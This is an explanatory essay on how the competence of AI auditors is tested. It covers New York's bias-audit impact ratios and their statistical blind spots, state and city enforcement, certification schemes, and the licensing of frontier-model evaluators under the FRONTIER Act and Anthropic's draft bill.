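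impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with Local Law 144, although a rejected applicant could use the figure to help sue under other laws.

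### What the ratio can't reveal

Even a perfect ratio doesn't show that a tool is fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group could do it well:

| | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Women | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified man has an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman only 40%. An auditor can't detect this disparity without knowing who was qualified, and the required calculation doesn't use that information. A useless tool that picked applicants at random would also score close to 1.0 in a large sample.

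A bad ratio can mislead too. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of all applicants for office jobs, whatever their sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to the warehouse and the rest to the office, while 80 of 100 women apply to the office and the rest to the warehouse, the tool selects 42% of the men and 18% of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although men and women are selected at the same rate within each job. An auditor who thinks to split the data by job will see that the gap comes from which jobs men and women applied for.

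Ratios also look reassuring when a tool rejects few people. If 96% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is 0.94, but the tool rejects the second group two and a half times as often. For tools that give scores, the comparison at the median may be irrelevant to an employer that interviews only the top 5%, because two groups that match at the median can still differ widely at the top.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an auditor leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 4,000 applicants, a group of 79 could be left out. Ratios for small groups are very unstable, which is a statistical reason to exclude them, but a tool may also work worst for groups that were rare in its training data. The auditor must at least report how many applicants were left out because their category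 was unknown. The law doesn't cover age, so this kind of audit would not show whether a ranking program marks down older applicants.

A good auditor would look into most of these problems without being told to, but an auditor who does only the required calculations also satisfies the law and can charge less.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

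The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, some of which may involve the same company, according to the compliance blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Because both teams reviewed the same companies, the gap can't be due to a difference in which employers they picked. Either the state applied a stricter standard or the city missed many problems.

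The state auditors also found that the department lacked the technical expertise to assess these tools and had made little use of the city's own technology office. Expertise matters when an employer says its software only sorts applications and so falls outside the law, since an official would need to understand the software to disagree. The lack of expertise explains less about why the department's reviews missed possible violations, because checking whether a company has posted a bias audit on its website takes no technical knowledge. Better procedures might have caught many of these violations without new engineers.

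Complaints couldn't make up for weak reviews. The state auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, and the city routed only three correctly. Few applicants would know to call anyway. The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them and that the department had trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing.

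The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither step sets a standard of competence for bias auditors. The Comptroller examined the city's work rather than the auditors', so we still don't know how often the auditors' published ratios are wrong.

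Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice of AI use and has banned discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A court may later examine whether an employer's tool discriminated, so an Illinois employer that hires an auditor has more reason to want a good one than a New York employer that only wants to post the document Local Law 144 requires.

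### Standards and certificates

Several organizations have tried to define what an AI auditor should know. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC started with certification bodies, the firms a company can hire to check it against a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes an "AI management system", meaning a company's policies, risk assessments, records and assigned responsibilities for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their audit teams and the time they must allow for an audit.

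An audit team needs the right knowledge as a group, so one AI specialist can make up for colleagues who have no AI knowledge. A certificate usually runs for three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a full reassessment at the end. That schedule is reasonable for checking whether a company still follows its procedures, but slow for checking a product that may change every month.

The certificate also covers the management system rather than the AI. A company could have an excellent procedure for testing its hiring tool, follow it, record everything, and still sell a tool that underrates qualified women. An employer therefore can't take the certificate as proof that the tool is fair.

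ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate for individuals in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognized audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor, which normally requires five years of experience. They then take an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions on governing, running and auditing AI. To keep the certificate, they must complete ten hours of AI-related education a year.

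This is stricter than New York's requirement, because an examination can at least exclude people who don't know what a false positive is. But holders take it only once, and the yearly hours have the same weakness as the hours accountants must report. Someone who passed in 2025 could still hold the certificate in 2030 without ever having examined an AI agent.

The British government wants to build a profession around "AI assurance", the business of testing and checking AI systems for others. In a September 2025 plan, it said it would bring together professional bodies and other organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a framework of the skills that assurance work requires. The framework could lead to certification or registration of individuals, but there is no entry requirement yet. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Agreeing on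 the skills before testing people for them makes sense, although a voluntary code won't stop an incompetent auditor from finding clients.

No published study appears to show that auditors with any of these credentials find more faults than auditors without them. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run for bias audits. Researchers could give certified and uncertified auditors the same set of applicant records, with planted errors such as duplicate applicants, two jobs pooled into one, and a change of model halfway through the year. These errors are clear-cut, so the researchers could count how many each auditor found.

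### Accountants who audit with AI

Financial auditing has nearly everything that AI auditing lacks, including long training, examinations, registration and regulators who inspect finished work. Yet financial auditors still don't know how well their own AI tools perform. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. None of the six formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Those that monitored the tools mostly counted how often staff used them.

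Usage figures can hide both successes and failures. Suppose a client's accounts contain 100,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. An AI tool flags 1,000 entries, including 80 of the wrong ones. An auditor who checked 1,000 entries at random would expect to find only one error, so the tool could be a large improvement.

But 920 of the tool's flags are false alarms. After checking a few hundred of these, a tired auditor may start to approve flagged entries without examining them properly. If the team dismisses a quarter of the real errors that the tool flagged, it finds 60 instead of 80, and 40 remain in the accounts. Either way, the firm's records would show only that the team used the tool. To find out how many real errors the team dismissed, the firm would have to plant known errors or have a second team recheck a sample of the flags.

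Comparing audits that used an AI tool with audits that didn't would be less reliable, because firms may choose the tool for clients with tidy electronic records, whose audits would have gone well anyway.

The FRC's finding doesn't mean that the tools made audits worse. Large firms have specialists who test software before audit teams use it. The partner who signs the accounts can rely on their expertise for how a tool works in general, but can't know how well it worked on a particular client unless somebody measures it.

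### Licensing the evaluators of leading models

Judging whether a developer has done enough to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon takes much rarer skills than a bias audit. No US licence exists for this work, and evaluators depend on developers for access. Anthropic, for example, says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Whether evaluators should need a licence became a national dispute in 2026.

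The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require a yearly outside audit of "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce.

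In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would only require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and would let them certify themselves.

| | Yearly auditor (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Evaluator (Anthropic's draft) |
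|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Check whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Assess models and practices for catastrophic risk |
| Test of competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of working with technical experts | Government approval of its methods and independence | Self-certification |
| Licence | No | Yes | No |
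| Who hires it | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Both bills therefore allow unlicensed auditors, though the FRONTIER Act would require a licence for the harder task of judging whether a model is acceptably safe. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised is much like other compliance work, but a verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is how the bill defines acceptable safety. Competent people will disagree about that, as the experts in the TASTE study often did about safety proposals.

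To get a licence, an organization would have to describe its tests and methods, the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find every part of this plan adequate, and could consult expert panels. The verifier would report at least every six months, and also within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

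The bill's most original provision would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier could lose its licence for relying on a saturated benchmark, however much training it had completed. This is the most direct requirement of continuing competence in any of these schemes, but it would work only if officials noticed that the benchmark was saturated.

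A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This rewards vigilance, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, and developers may then overlook the important ones.

### The arguments over a licence

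The best-known argument for licensing is that unlicensed auditors would compete on price. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". New York's bias audits have the same weakness. Mistakes would be more serious under Anthropic's draft bill, because the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, as *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

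Supporters also argue that licensing adapts better than detailed technical rules. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, likes the idea of competing verifiers that can improve their methods and can lose their licences if their work fails.

An experiment in another industry supports Bullock's worry but suggests that a licence wouldn't be enough. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they found that these auditors were about 80% less likely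 to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories they audited also cut their emissions. The researchers got these results without changing what the auditors knew.

Under both American bills, the developer would still choose its evaluator. The bills forbid developers from making an auditor's or evaluator's fee depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If officials chose cases at random and used a different verifier, these assessments would resemble the rechecks in Gujarat.

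Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "qualified" evaluators and for governments and industry to develop standards for them, but says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach while the field matures. This approach has some merit, because few organizations can assess the most advanced models, and strict licensing might leave developers with only one or two to choose from. The FRONTIER Act seems to anticipate such a shortage. Developers' deadlines would start running only when a licensed verifier has room for a client, and the Act would require a yearly report to Congress on the state of the market.

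Licensing also takes time. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, its licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first verifier got its licence at the end of March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire a verifier, and the first regular report might not arrive until September 2029. Anyone could register much sooner under Anthropic's draft.

Another objection is that the government may choose evaluators badly. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would issue the licences. An office without technical staff would have to judge a verifier's methods by how convincing the application sounded. An administration could also punish a verifier for an unwelcome finding by revoking its licence. Hashim, though very critical of Anthropic's draft,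 describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch".

These are good reasons to issue provisional licences at first and to protect the office from interference. They don't justify the most rigid feature of Anthropic's draft, which, according to Hashim, would never let the Department of Commerce set standards for evaluators. This restriction also contradicts Anthropic's own call for such standards. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would revise it to clarify that states keep an important role in areas such as evaluator standards.

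That role matters because states are already acting. Illinois passed a law requiring outside auditors to check whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes the law as stronger than anything before it. A Massachusetts proposal would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing duties of this kind on developers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. A single national standard would spare evaluators from satisfying several states at once, but only the federal government could strengthen it if it proved too weak.

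A licence would also do little about missing evidence. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A verifier who arrives in June can rerun a developer's test, but can't find out why the testers stopped in March unless somebody recorded the reason.

OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January, when the new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass it first.
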